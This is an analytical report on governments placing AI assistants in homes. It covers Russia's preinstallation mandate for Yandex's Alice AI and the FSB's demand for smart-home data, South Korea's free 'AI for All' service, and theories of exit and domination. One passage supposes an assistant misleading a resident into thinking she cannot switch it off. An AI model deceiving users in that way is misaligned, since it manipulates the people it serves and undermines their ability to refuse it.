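# State-mandated AI in the home: loss of exit, surveillance and concentrated power

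## What the arrangement is and what it means to be unable to leave

State-mandated AI in the home is an arrangement in which a government puts an AI service into people's homes and residents cannot, in practice, get rid of it. The arrangement has four parts. The first is a mandate, meaning a legal duty to install, carry or accept the system. This duty may fall on residents, or it may fall on phone makers, landlords or utilities, in which case residents never receive an order. The second is an operator, which runs the service day to day and may be a ministry, a state company or a private contractor. The third is a presence in the home, through a phone, speaker, television, meter or wall panel. The fourth is the lack of a workable exit, meaning that residents cannot refuse, disable or remove the system and still lead an ordinary life.

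The arrangement centres on a shared AI service, a single system that serves many households. The operator controls its model, updates and records.

Each of the following cases shows some of these parts, but none shows all of them. Russia's preinstalled assistant and South Korea's free assistant for every resident are the closest in technology. Smart meters, two Indian systems and two Chinese ones don't involve a conversational assistant, but they show more about compulsion.

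### What AI adds to older household equipment

Governments have long required equipment in homes, such as smoke alarms and water meters. An official who reads an old dial meter learns only the running total of water or power the household has used. An AI assistant differs from such a meter in four relevant ways.

The AI in the home interprets ordinary speech. Speech recognition turns talk into text, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language) can sort that text by topic, mood or apparent intention. A state that wanted to monitor conversations in a million homes would now mostly need computing power, where it would once have needed a very large number of human listeners.

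Unlike a water meter, the assistant can also use conversation to steer a resident towards one clinic over another, or mislead her into thinking she has no right to switch it off. It books appointments, pays bills and files forms for her, so it needs standing permission to use her accounts and identity. Whoever controls the assistant controls how it uses that permission.

Finally, one update can change the assistant in every home. If the model runs on central servers, the operator can alter its behaviour by replacing the model or editing the instructions it receives before each conversation. The device looks the same after such a change, so an inspector who approved it in March does not know much about what it does in April. The operator needs the update channel to repair security holes, but can also use it to add new forms of monitoring.

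### Four levels of exit

Officials and companies use "opt out" for several different freedoms: to decline a system at the start, to disable it later, to remove it altogether, or to live normally without it. A resident can have some of these freedoms without others, as an invented household illustrates.

Ana rents a flat with her elderly father and teenage son in a city whose housing authority offers every tenant an assistant panel. She ticks the box to decline it, but the contractor installs one by mistake. She turns it off at a physical switch that cuts the power, and a week later a technician removes it for free and apologises. Nobody pressures her at any stage.

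Over the next year the local clinic moves its bookings to the assistant. The school starts sending absence notices through it. The pension office wants Ana's father to confirm each month, by voice, that he is still alive. He can do this at a counter instead, but the counter is across the city and opens two mornings a week, when Ana works. Her bank begins to hold for three days any payment she has not confirmed through the assistant. In November she asks for the panel back.

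Ana faced practical compulsion, which means that a system stays optional in law but people need it to get services, work or payments. This can happen without anyone planning it. The clinic, the school and the bank each save money by closing a channel that few people still use. Every closure pushes more people onto the assistant, which makes the next closure easier to justify. A statute guaranteeing Ana's right to remove the panel would not have helped her, because she already had that right.

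### What is left when people cannot leave

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what happens to an institution when its users can no longer go elsewhere. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people can respond to a declining firm, association or government in two ways. They can exit, by leaving or buying from someone else, or they can use voice, by trying to change the institution from within. A household can use voice by complaining, voting, suing or protesting. Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and complain even though they could leave.

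Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) give managers different signals. A firm in a competitive market can watch its sales, investigate a fall and improve the product, even if no customer explains what was wrong. A monopoly's dissatisfied customers keep buying, so it has to learn about problems from complaints, if it learns about them at all. When a government closes exit from a household system, only voice is left to discipline the operator.

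Hirschman saw a drawback to easy exit, because he thought that people who use exit or voice to express their discontent are often less likely to use the other. In his example, parents who dislike a failing public school move their children to private ones. The public school does not necessarily improve, and its officials may be glad that the parents who complained have gone. On this view, a mandate has an advantage if it also binds ministers, judges and journalists, because influential people then have a personal reason to get the assistant's faults fixed.

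People who cannot leave may also say nothing. Brian Barry argued against Hirschman in 1974 that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, and that a person can decide against both. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder went further in a 2017 formal model, in which a government gives way only to citizens whose support it needs and who could credibly withdraw it. They concluded that voice has power only when people can also exit. That seems too strong, because their model treats politics as a fight over a fixed sum between players who already know everything relevant, so no one can tell the government anything new by complaining. Governments have also faced mass protests over fuel prices, which people join partly because they cannot do without fuel.

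The worst arrangement may be a partial exit that only some people can afford. Suppose a wealthier neighbour of Ana's pays for an accountant to deal with the tax office and for a private clinic with a human receptionist. He can live without the panel, so he no longer has a reason to spend his time, his contacts or his lawyer on complaints about it. The families who remain are the least able to complain, although they have the most reason to. A system with a formal opt-out could therefore be under less pressure to improve than one that nobody can leave. Complaints are weaker still where residents make them through the assistant itself, because the operator then runs the channel for complaints about its own conduct.

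### Why a well-behaved system can still wrong people

Hirschman's argument concerns institutions that get worse, so it does not cover an unremovable system that works well under a decent government. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the most developed account of what would be wrong with such a system. He writes in the republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other, and calls such subjection domination.

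Pettit develops the idea against Isaiah Berlin, who held that a choice is free when other people leave all its options open, like a row of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. A person who walks through one has done what she wanted, but only because the doorkeeper let her. In the Roman version, a slave with a kindly master may go years without being beaten but is still a slave. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first can interfere with it at its own discretion and with little difficulty or danger, whether or not it ever does.

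Suppose the panel is back on Ana's wall, the operator keeps recordings but never misuses them, and the assistant gives her father good advice about his pension. The family's privacy still depends on the operator's continuing goodwill if the operator could start searching those recordings tomorrow, or quietly change the advice, with few consequences for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry cites Joseph Priestley, who in the eighteenth century described the lightly governed American colonies as living in servitude because the power that let England take one penny from them would also let it take their last. An update channel gives the operator the same kind of power. If the operator may send whatever it likes through the channel, a harmless first update gives little assurance about later ones.

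Pettit distinguishes three ways to hinder a choice, and a household assistant could involve all of them. An agent can remove an option, as when a landlord forbids tenants to take the panel down. An agent can misrepresent an option, as when the assistant falsely tells Ana that she may not switch it off. An agent can also replace an option by attaching a penalty to it. Ana can still live without the panel, but doing so now means losing her mornings at the pension counter, so Pettit would count it as a different option from the one she had before.

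Unlike a penalty, an offer that people can turn down adds an option and leaves the old ones as they were, so a new discount for households that use the assistant does not by itself make anyone less free. A benefit that people cannot turn down reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty, however welcome it is. One test of a free national service is therefore whether people who refuse it keep what they had before it arrived.

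Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, accepts that domination matters only insofar as individual people are its victims. But usually only one person consents on behalf of a household. If Ana accepts the panel, its microphone also picks up her son and her father, neither of whom consented.

A serious objection is that all this only restates a familiar worry about risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others argue that non-domination is just security against interference. Imagine two countries where the operator is equally unlikely to misuse household recordings, in one because the minister is honest and in the other because courts and technical limits restrain the operator. On this objection, residents of the two countries are equally free, and talk of masters adds nothing.

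Pettit replies that the two kinds of security call for different remedies. Someone who cares only about the odds could try to improve the master's character, while a republican would try to reduce his power or other people's dependence on him. This shows that the two situations differ, but less clearly that they differ in freedom, and a determined critic can say that only the odds matter. The practical gap is small, though, for equipment that stays in the home through several changes of government. An honest minister can lose office at the next election, so anyone who takes the odds seriously over twenty years also has reason to want the courts and the technical limits. The two sides still disagree where misuse is improbable and safeguards are expensive, because a critic would weigh the cost against the risk, while a republican would be much slower to give up the safeguards.

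Nobody can opt out of the state either, and most people do not regard taxes or traffic law as servitude. Pettit agrees that a state does not dominate people merely because they cannot escape it, since no agent created or maintains the worldwide system of states that makes it inescapable. This reasoning does not seem to apply to a household mandate, which a particular ministry or legislature drew up and could repeal. For such decisions Pettit proposes the "tough-luck test", which requires that people on the losing side of a law have reason to think they were unlucky, and no reason to think a hostile or indifferent will was behind it. They can think so only if they share control over lawmakers equally with everyone else, through elections, courts, independent media and the other means of contesting decisions.

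A mandate could pass that test, for example if an elected parliament debated it openly, voted for it and remained ready to repeal it. But that vote settles only whether the system goes into homes, not what the operator may do afterwards with each update and stored record. If nobody outside can contest the operator's decisions, the operator dominates residents even though the mandate began with a democratic vote. Domination is also not the only concern. Few people would want to live with an assistant that corrected them all day, even if it followed published rules exactly and so dominated nobody.

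### The reasons governments give, and four questions for each case

Governments have several reasons for wanting such systems, some of them good. A public service can reach poorer and older people who would go without useful AI if they had to pay for it. The case for compulsion is strongest for safety, because a faulty fire alarm in one flat endangers the whole building. Officials also argue that a fraud check will not catch the people it is meant for if anyone may skip it. They also want independence from foreign suppliers, who could raise prices, withdraw a service or pass data to their own governments.

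These reasons support different policies. Equal access is a reason to offer a service to everyone, but not an obvious reason to stop anyone from refusing it. Independence is a reason to build or buy domestically, but it supports a mandate only if a domestic product could not find enough users without one. Safety and fraud prevention can justify compulsion, but only for a particular function. The argument for requiring smoke alarms, for example, does not justify requiring a microphone that records conversation.

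Four questions make it possible to compare cases that look quite unlike each other:

1. Who requires the system, and on whom does the legal duty fall?
2. Who runs it from day to day, and to whom does that operator answer?
3. What can it see and do, both now and after an update?
4. What does refusing it cost, counting lost services, time and money as well as legal penalties?

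## Russia: a preinstalled AI assistant and the security service's demand for smart-home data

Of the five cases, Russia's comes closest to a legal mandate for a general AI assistant. Russian law already requires companies to preinstall Alice AI, the assistant of the Russian search company Yandex, on new phones and tablets from 1 January 2027. The government has also drafted rules that would give such an assistant much deeper access to a phone, but by late November 2026 there was no report that it had adopted them. Separately, the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, has demanded round-the-clock access to data from Yandex's smart-home system, which people buy voluntarily.

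### How the preinstallation law works

The mandate began as a competition measure. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it in November 2019 as law No. 425-FZ, an amendment to the consumer protection statute. According to CNews' *Путин* (2026), the press called it the "law against Apple" because Apple does not let distributors add programs to its devices. The law firm ALRUD's *Mandatory pre-installation of Russian applications* (2021) traced the law to a wave of cases in which global companies had abused their dominance of digital markets, leaving small Russian developers with little bargaining power. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Cabinet mandates pre-installed Russian-made apps on all new devices* (2020), the government first planned to start in July 2020. The date slipped to January 2021 and then to 1 April.

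A decree of November 2020 set out the details for phones, tablets, computers and smart televisions. A manufacturer can install each program in full or put an icon on the screen that downloads it when selected. It can also show a dialogue box that the buyer cannot skip when first turning on the device. The programs must be free and must remain after updates, repairs and a factory reset.

The government renews the list every year. According to Schneider Group's *Mandatory pre-installation of Russian software on electronic devices from 01.01.2021*, developers apply by 1 April and the government approves the list by 1 August. A program needs at least 500,000 users in the previous year to qualify. This rule keeps obscure programs off people's phones, but it also favours programs already on the list, because reaching every buyer of a new device helps them meet the threshold again.

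Companies that ignore the law face a fine of up to 200,000 roubles. Since September 2025 the law has also treated a phone without the required software as substandard, according to 76.ru's *Приложения, которые появятся на каждом новом смартфоне* (2026). Buyers can presumably bring claims against sellers of such phones. RuStore, a Russian app store, and Max, a state-backed messenger from the social media company VK, also became compulsory that month.

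Apple has been the main holdout. Under a special arrangement described by Jin (2026) in *Правительство России утвердило список приложений для предустановки в 2027 году*, its devices have only offered the Russian programs during first setup. Apple refused to preinstall Max and RuStore, and in the summer of 2026 the Federal Antimonopoly Service opened a case against it. Sobaka.ru's *Установка RuStore на «умных» телевизорах станет обязательной* puts the threatened fine at up to 4 billion roubles. In October, Anton Nemkin, a senior member of the Duma's committee on digital development, said manufacturers must carry the Russian programs to continue doing business in the country, according to Klerk.ru's *Обновленный список российского ПО для предустановки вступит в силу с 2027 года*.

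### What the 2027 list puts on each device

The list has included a voice assistant since its first version, for 2021. That assistant was Marusya, now a VK product. The order the government published on 31 July 2026 replaces Marusya with Alice AI and otherwise changes very little. The list has forty entries, and the assistant does not appear on every kind of device.

| Device | Entries on the 2027 list | Yandex's assistant |
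| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones and tablets | 19 | Alice AI, plus the separate app "Yandex with Alice" |
| Computers | 3 | Neither |
| Smart televisions | 18 | "Yandex with Alice" only |
| Smart speakers | Outside the law | No duty to install anything |

The phone and computer entries come from *Кабмин утвердил перечень приложений, обязательных для предустановки в 2027 году* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's own newspaper. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин утвердил список приложений для предустановки на устройства* (2026) confirms that televisions have a separate list but does not itemise it. The itemised list comes from *Правительство утвердило список обязательного ПО на 2027 год* on the-geek.ru, a minor technology site. There is good reason to trust it, because its eighteen television programs, added to the nineteen for phones and three for computers, match the official total of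 forty.

The mandate therefore puts a version of the assistant on televisions, though the app can hear people only if the set or its remote control has a microphone. The mandate does not cover smart speakers. The list of apps required on televisions will probably grow. In November 2026 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree that makes it possible to require RuStore on smart televisions, and the digital ministry has until 1 March 2027 to propose the change to the list, according to v102.ru's *В России RuStore станет обязательным приложением на Smart-TV*.

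### The draft rules for a "system assistant"

Alice AI is one application among many on the 2027 list. The Ministry of Digital Development wants to create a more powerful category, and in early August 2026 it published a draft that would replace the term "voice assistant" with "system assistant". According to CNews' *В России вводят обязательную предустановку бесплатных ИИ-помощников на гаджеты* (2026), a system assistant is an AI program that lets the user work with the device, its operating system and its installed applications by voice, text and visual input.

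Under the August version, a device would show the buyer a list of Russian and foreign assistants at first switch-on, and the buyer could pick one or decline them all. The manufacturer would have to give the chosen assistant the same updates, settings and place in the interface as its own. The ministry wanted to remove the advantage of manufacturers' built-in services, according to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры хочет дать пользователям право выбора ИИ-помощника при первом включении устройств*. This reasoning has some merit, because an assistant that comes with the operating system can answer a spoken command while the phone lies on a table, and a rival that the user must open first can hardly compete.

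Meduza's *Yandex’s AI assistant could gain expanded permissions on mobile devices* quotes a passage from the same draft about the assistant's access to "system functions, applications, notifications, authorization, and hardware capabilities". The ministry later took the draft off the public portal to rework it, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры дорабатывает проект о выборе ИИ-помощника на мобильных устройствах*.

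In September the business daily Kommersant read the reworked text, and its article *Во всех телефонах страны* suggests that the text had changed considerably from the August version. The new text would add to the compulsory software any program containing an AI model with official "national" or "sovereign" status. It would also create rules for preinstalling a default system assistant, the one that responds when the owner presses the assistant button or speaks the command. Until now only the Russian search engine has had such rules.

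The default assistant would then receive "all special permissions". Normally an application on a phone runs in its own compartment and must ask the owner before it uses the microphone or reads anything outside. The draft would change this in several ways:

- Background services would let the assistant keep running, and send notifications, while the owner is doing something else.
- Automatic updates would let Yandex replace the program without asking the owner each time.
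- Voice activation would require the phone to keep listening for the command that wakes the assistant, even with the application closed.
- Access to text messages, notifications and other applications would let it read and act across the phone. Banks often send login codes by text message, so this matters more than it may seem to.

The last of these comes from an IT industry source who described the text to Kommersant and complained that it would give one commercial product wide opportunities to make money from people's data. An earlier Kommersant source said the access could extend to banking apps.

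Kommersant reports that the September draft would also prevent owners from deleting the assistant. Current rules let people remove preinstalled programs other than app stores, and the draft would add the assistant to that exception.

### Could people still refuse it?

The ministry told Kommersant that use of the assistant must be voluntary. Yandex disputed the report. It said that the text does not contain the word "non-removable" and requires a way to switch the assistant off, and that owners could choose a different assistant in the settings. The regional news site pln-pskov.ru compared the two versions and concluded that both were partly right, because owners would not have to use the assistant and could disable it, but could not delete it.

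That seems right, because a clause that adds assistants to a list of exceptions would take away the right to delete them without using the word "non-removable", and it could still allow an off switch. Yandex's denial, as the press reported it, is about the wording and doesn't address the exception.

According to androidinsider.ru's *Алису AI сделают неудаляемой на смартфонах* (2026), a disabled program stays in the phone's memory but does not run, update itself or send notifications. If that holds, someone who can disable Alice AI but not delete it loses a little storage space and not much privacy. But because the program must survive a factory reset, a reset would probably bring it back switched on. Changing the default assistant is weaker still, since Alice AI would remain installed and another program would answer the button.

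Yandex also denied that Alice AI would get unlimited access to data and banking apps. It said that Android's security mechanisms limit the program and that it can work with data only after the owner explicitly permits it. This seems to conflict with the draft, which grants "all special permissions" in advance. RATEK, a trade association of electronics manufacturers and sellers, raised the same problem with the ministry, saying that the text requires the assistant to have end-to-end access to the operating system but also lets the user forbid that access. Whenever a user refused, the maker of the operating system would automatically be in breach.

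This may be the most important objection for residents, although RATEK raised it on behalf of companies. A manufacturer that risks a penalty each time someone refuses has a reason to make refusing difficult, for example by putting the switch several menus deep. The ministry could fix this with one sentence stating that the duty ends if the owner refuses.

RATEK's other complaints are more practical. Because foreign companies design and build the devices and operating systems, RATEK wants a study of how those systems grant access before Russia legislates on the matter. It says that background updates without the user's permission are technically impossible on closed, certified operating systems, because they break the security architecture and could cause leaks. It also wants at least five months to adapt production lines after an assistant is formally added to the list, and a pause until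 the ministry has assessed the draft's effects and held a public discussion. The distributor Marvel added that any change to a mass-market specification tends to affect the price.

Even if the government adopted the September text unchanged, the assistant would spread only as people replaced their devices. Russians bought 24.2 million smartphones in 2025 and 14.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Use of Alice AI is already growing quickly without the rule. Yandex says that 41 million people use it each week, five times as many as a year earlier.

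### Putin's "choice window"

At the bank Sber's AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, President Vladimir Putin called for every mobile operating system in Russia to show a "choice window", so that citizens are not given just one preinstalled AI application, and a foreign one at that. Interfax's *Путин потребовал обеспечить россиянам выбор между отечественными и иностранными ИИ-агентами* quotes him as saying that people would choose which model or AI agent to use, including those of Russian companies.

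Putin's proposal sounds like the ministry's August draft, except that the draft let the buyer decline every assistant, while Putin spoke only of choosing between them. His proposal is also compatible with the September text, because a window can determine which assistant answers without affecting which ones stay on the phone.

Putin said the window still had to be arranged, and there were no reports by then that the government had adopted either version. The November decree on televisions seems to be a separate measure, since v102.ru's account of it mentions only the app store. Therefore, only the list takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the exception in the existing rules still covers only app stores on that date, buyers will have the right to delete Alice AI, although phones do not always make this easy. According to androidinsider.ru, manufacturer-installed programs often have a "disable"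 button instead of a "delete" button.

### The FSB and the smart speaker

Yandex launched its assistant Alice in 2017 and counted more than 64 million users by October 2024. Alice runs on phones and on smart speakers that can control other devices in the home. In June 2025 a Moscow justice of the peace fined Yandex 10,000 roubles (about $124) for refusing to give the FSB round-the-clock remote access to data from this smart-home system. Meduza's *Always listening* calls it the first case of its kind in Russia.

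On 28 May the FSB drew up a report stating that Yandex had not complied. The judge imposed the fine on 10 June, it took legal effect on 27 June, and the press noticed only in late August. According to www1.ru, the complaint came from the FSB's 12th Centre, which said it had not received access to the service's information system to the extent the rules require. The Centre relied on paragraph 12 of the Rules for storing and providing information. The judge applied Article 19.5 of the Administrative Code, which penalises disobeying a lawful order from a state body.

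According to the account of the ruling, the FSB asked for user identifiers, registration data, authorisation information, and changes to the phone numbers or email addresses linked to an account. These account details would help an officer establish who owns a particular speaker and keep track of that person through a change of phone number, but they would not reveal what anyone said near it. Headlines about a listening speaker therefore gave a misleading idea of the request.

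There are two reasons not to be too reassured. The account of the ruling introduces these items with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. Remote access at all hours would also give the FSB a standing connection, so it would presumably not have to send Yandex a request about each person, and Yandex would have no requests to refuse.

Whether the FSB could get audio depends partly on what Yandex holds. The developers say that the speaker sends only commands addressed to the assistant to Yandex's servers, and a 2019 test by the internet freedom project Roskomsvoboda supported this, though Yandex has had years to update the software since. Even if nothing has changed, the servers receive some of what people say at home. The Yarovaya law, a set of counter-terrorism amendments from 2016, requires companies to store customers' voice recordings for six months. The lawyer Maksim Ali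 said that the ruling may indicate a broader reading of that law, under which "virtually any IT company infrastructure" could fall under the FSB's demands. If that reading extends to commands spoken to Alice, which is unclear from reports of the June ruling, the FSB can legally demand recordings as well.

Evgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human rights group First Department, suggested that the FSB would use every function of the system, listening to people's exchanges with the speaker and accessing other devices in the home. He may well be right about what the agency wants, but this is a prediction. The case supports only the narrower claim that the FSB wanted permanent access to account data and Yandex did not provide it.

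Yandex seems to have refused largely for financial reasons. An industry source told the newspaper Vedomosti that supplying the data would be expensive and technically complex, so paying the fines is easier. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* adds that the same judge had previously fined Yandex over other services, 10,000 roubles each time. The company has also resisted on legal grounds. When the FSB asked about decryption keys for its mail and file storage in 2019, Yandex replied that the legislation did not require it to hand them over.

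A company that leaves one required program off a phone risks a fine twenty times larger than the one Yandex paid for refusing the security service. Households with Alice speakers have therefore had some protection, but only while the fine for refusing is low and Yandex calculates that refusing is worth it. Parliament could raise that fine quickly, and Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination.

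If Ali is right about the law's reach, it would also cover the servers behind a default phone assistant, although the speaker case does not concern phones. Those servers could hold the contents of messages and notifications as well as spoken commands.

### A values test for models, and what the assistant said about Max

The government is also interested in what an assistant tells people. In July 2026 Putin signed a law on the development of AI that creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", for large foundation models (general-purpose models that developers build into many different products). To obtain either status, a developer must show that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Accredited laboratories can check this with the ministry's approval, according to the investigative outlet The Insider.

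On its own, such a test might serve as an optional quality mark, but the September draft would limit the compulsory system assistant to models with one of these statuses. A model would therefore have to pass a state-approved examination of its values before it could become the default on new Russian phones. It is unclear how a laboratory would measure spiritual and moral values, and a vague standard gives whoever applies it a good deal of discretion.

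Putin defended the general idea in his November speech. He cited research on "subliminal learning", the finding that one neural network can pass traits and preferences to another of similar design through the data it generates. He argued that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people. The worry is reasonable, since an assistant that talks to much of the population every day could shift opinion without anyone noticing. But it applies equally to a model whose values the state has approved, and the Russian proposals would have that model preinstalled on phones, an advantage other models would not have.

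So far the state's control over answers looks weak. In August 2026 the independent outlet Verstka found that the Alice assistant inside Max was telling users to install other messengers, naming Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp. Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia’s state-backed Max messenger* describes the replies. When users asked about security, the assistant said that Max lacks end-to-end encryption, which would stop the company from reading messages, and that it sends data to VK's servers, which government agencies could obtain on a lawful request. It recommended keeping Max on a separate "maxphone", away from banking apps and private chats, or using the browser version and denying the app permanent access to contacts, location, microphone and camera.

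A Russian company's model, inside a messenger that the state requires on every new phone, gave advice that a privacy campaigner might give. It had probably learned this from the open internet, where many people have written similar things about Max. The evidence is one outlet's set of conversations, and chatbots answer the same question differently on different days. Still, it suggests that passing a laboratory test would not guarantee what a model tells people at home. These answers may not last, because Yandex could change them in a single update, and people outside the company might not know who had asked for the change.

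### The four questions

The government requires device makers, importers and sellers to preinstall the Alice AI assistant, under an order it renews each year. Russians have no legal duty to use the assistant or to own a smart speaker.

Yandex, the private company that runs the assistant, answers to customers who can still go elsewhere. But it also needs the ministry, which prepares the list and would approve the checks on its model, and the FSB claims a right to its data. In the speaker case, the company's costs happened to give it a reason to protect its users' privacy. It might not have such a reason again, particularly if it came to depend on official status for its place on new phones.

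From January 2027, the permissions each owner grants will mainly determine what the assistant can see and do, as with other applications. The September draft would extend its access to messages, notifications and other programs, allow background updates, and make Alice AI or another approved model the default.

Residents can refuse the assistant with little consequence at present. They can ignore it, disable it or, under the existing rules, delete it, and no reported measure makes a pension, a payment or a doctor's appointment depend on it. The consequences are more serious for the companies that supply the devices, which may be fined or lose the Russian market if they refuse. The deletion exception would stop residents from deleting the assistant, but they could still ignore or disable it. They would lose more if banks and public offices began to route their business through whichever assistant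 came with the phone, and neither version of the draft, as reported, would prevent that.

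## South Korea: a free AI assistant for every resident

South Korea is preparing to offer its whole population a general AI assistant, and no law requires anyone to install or use it. The government partly funds the programme, AI for All, and three groups of companies run it. Ministers want its agents to deal with public offices on people's behalf.

As of 2 December 2026, the service had not launched. The science ministry had set the launch for 15 December, and the companies were still doing final reviews, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had told the cabinet on 1 December that the complete version might not arrive until late 2027. Pressian's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'* quotes him as saying that any South Korean national could use it, which leaves it unclear whether foreign residents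 could.

### Three private operators and public money

The ministry chose the three consortia from six applicants on 28 August. Two are led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT, and the third by Kakao, which owns the messenger KakaoTalk. Their partners include three card companies, a bank, a hospital, a property site and the appliance maker LG Electronics (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Most people will reach the assistant by phone, but KT also plans to put it on its internet television service.

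This year the state is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, the specialised chips that run large AI models. Under the July plan described by Kim and Han (2026) in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, the top-ranked applicant would get 256 and the others 128 each. The ministry kept the ranking private at the applicants' request. Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026) gives a goal of 15 million users, or about 29,000 per chip, so the companies will probably need considerable hardware of their own.

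From 2027 the government will also pay part of the running costs. 24 Kanal's *Южная Корея сделает искусственный интеллект бесплатным для всех 52 миллионов граждан*, citing the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, puts the 2027 budget at 250 billion won (about €155 million), or roughly €3 per resident. It says the programme runs to the end of 2030. But in May Bae promised free use with state support only until 2028, and said he would negotiate with the companies to keep it free after that. Under the July plan, the government would phase out support once the operators had enough users and their own revenue. Residents could therefore come to depend on the assistant just as the companies start looking for ways to make money from it.

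The operators must use other companies' models as well as their own. In July the government was aiming for at least 80% Korean models. By the selection in August the requirement was 50%, according to Han (2026) in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone”*. Naver, the country's largest internet company, did not take part. It was reportedly worried about the tight timetable and the requirement to use rivals' models, and it already offers its own free AI services.

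### What the chatbot and the agents do

AI for All combines a general chatbot with agents, which are programs that carry out tasks. The Kyunghyang Shinmun's *한글 쓰듯…‘모두의 AI’ 연내 쓴다* explains the difference using a passport application. A chatbot tells the user how to apply, while an agent would also find the forms and fill them in for the user to check.

The planned agents would issue certificates, book public facilities, recommend scholarships and apply for welfare. SK Telecom's would also handle authentication and payments, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. People who struggle with apps could use the agents by phone call or text message. The agents could also phone shops and government offices that have no software connection.

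The government is also running a wider programme of 46 AI projects at 27 public bodies, with 31 due in 2026 and 15 in 2027. OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로* lists tax advice, personalised health management and about 100 kinds of electronic certificate among those due in 2026. The government plans to connect such services to AI for All in stages, and eventually wants the assistant to tell people about services they have not asked for.

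The same list includes a system for detecting children and teenagers in crisis. There are no reports that it uses what families tell the assistant. But a child may well confide in a program that helps with homework, so the government would do well to decide whether the system may use those conversations before anyone connects the two.

In mid-November, it was still unclear which government records the agents could access. An industry source told Financial News that there was not yet a unified standard for how much access a privately built assistant could have to public data and administrative systems (*전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시*, 2026). Public bodies said they could not give blanket access to their records because each use must meet the legal conditions for that kind of data and that purpose. The government planned to decide on access after the beta test.

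The more useful the assistant becomes, the harder it is to limit it to one document at a time. An agent issuing a residence certificate only has to send a request and receive one document. An agent looking for every benefit a family could claim needs information about income, disability, housing and children, and a proactive service needs it before anyone asks for help.

The assistant will also have access to people's locations. Bae presented this as an advantage over foreign chatbots, whose users have to say where they are, and said the location data came from connections to public and telecoms services.

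### Consent, retention and access

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, planned to publish guidance on agents at the end of 2026, so the service could launch first. The commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said in September that one-time consent is not enough for an agent, and that an organisation should keep checking that the agent uses its permissions properly and be able to prove it.

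Consent is difficult here because permissions combine. MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026) reports the commission's concern that an agent's authority could expand unintentionally as it links services. A resident might let the assistant book clinic visits and, separately, sort her card payments. Together, the visits and payments could reveal an illness she never agreed to disclose.

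Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that build or use AI and presented the results to the commission. Choi (2026) reports in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* that these organisations generally had a person give final approval for payments, changes to personal data and transfers to outsiders. Eight were unsure who was responsible when several companies took part, and seven worried about how much of a user's authority an agent could take on. Six wanted clearer rules on keeping and deleting conversation logs and long-term memory.

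No data retention period for AI for All had been published by early December. This matters particularly for KT, whose plan includes "personalized memory", according to Han (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents 'AI for All'*. The ministry also had not settled how users could see their own records. iNews24's *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (2026) reports that in November the ministry told a member of parliament it was considering a right to view or obtain the records someone needs to prove harm.

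The commission's decision on Naver gives some idea of what it might require of AI for All. In May it cleared Naver's AI search chatbot on three conditions, according to Money Today's *네이버 AI 검색 'AI탭', 개인정보위 사전적정성 검토 통과* (2026). Naver must explain clearly how to refuse personalised answers, disclose which information it uses while guarding against leaks and misuse, and avoid inferring sensitive facts such as beliefs, health or sex life. By early December no similar review of AI for All had been reported, although its agents would do far more than a search tool.

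### The case for public AI

AI for All is a form of public AI, which a public body provides, funds or owns as a service for everyone. The case for it is strong. About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, but only around 2 million pay for it. The rest depend on free versions that foreign companies can restrict or withdraw. If good AI becomes necessary for studying, working or running a small shop, letting those companies control access would make existing inequalities worse.

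An assistant that can claim benefits is also valuable because many benefits reach only people who know about them and can manage the paperwork. An older person who does not use apps could ring the SK Telecom service, learn that she qualifies for help and apply in the same call. A private company has little reason to build this for people who will never be profitable customers.

Public AI could also limit the power of a few private firms. In Hirschman's terms, it gives their customers somewhere to go when a product gets worse. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust* that people will treat conversational assistants as friends even though the assistants serve the companies that run them. He wanted public models accountable to voters as well as to the market. In a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that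 states should build their own AI capacity for national security. President Lee Jae Myung used similar reasoning at the December cabinet meeting, saying "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*.

How much of this applies to South Korea depends on the form its public AI takes. The government mainly pays private companies to run a service, and lends them chips. Switzerland's public universities instead built and own a model, Apertus, in 2025. The United States has lent computing power to researchers, and Estonia has arranged access to a commercial chatbot for secondary schools.

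This improves people's access but does not give the public ownership of the main models. Kakao still answers to its shareholders, and the political accountability Schneier wanted comes only indirectly, through a ministry that sets conditions and is accountable to parliament. People can, however, choose among three domestic operators, which is itself a safeguard.

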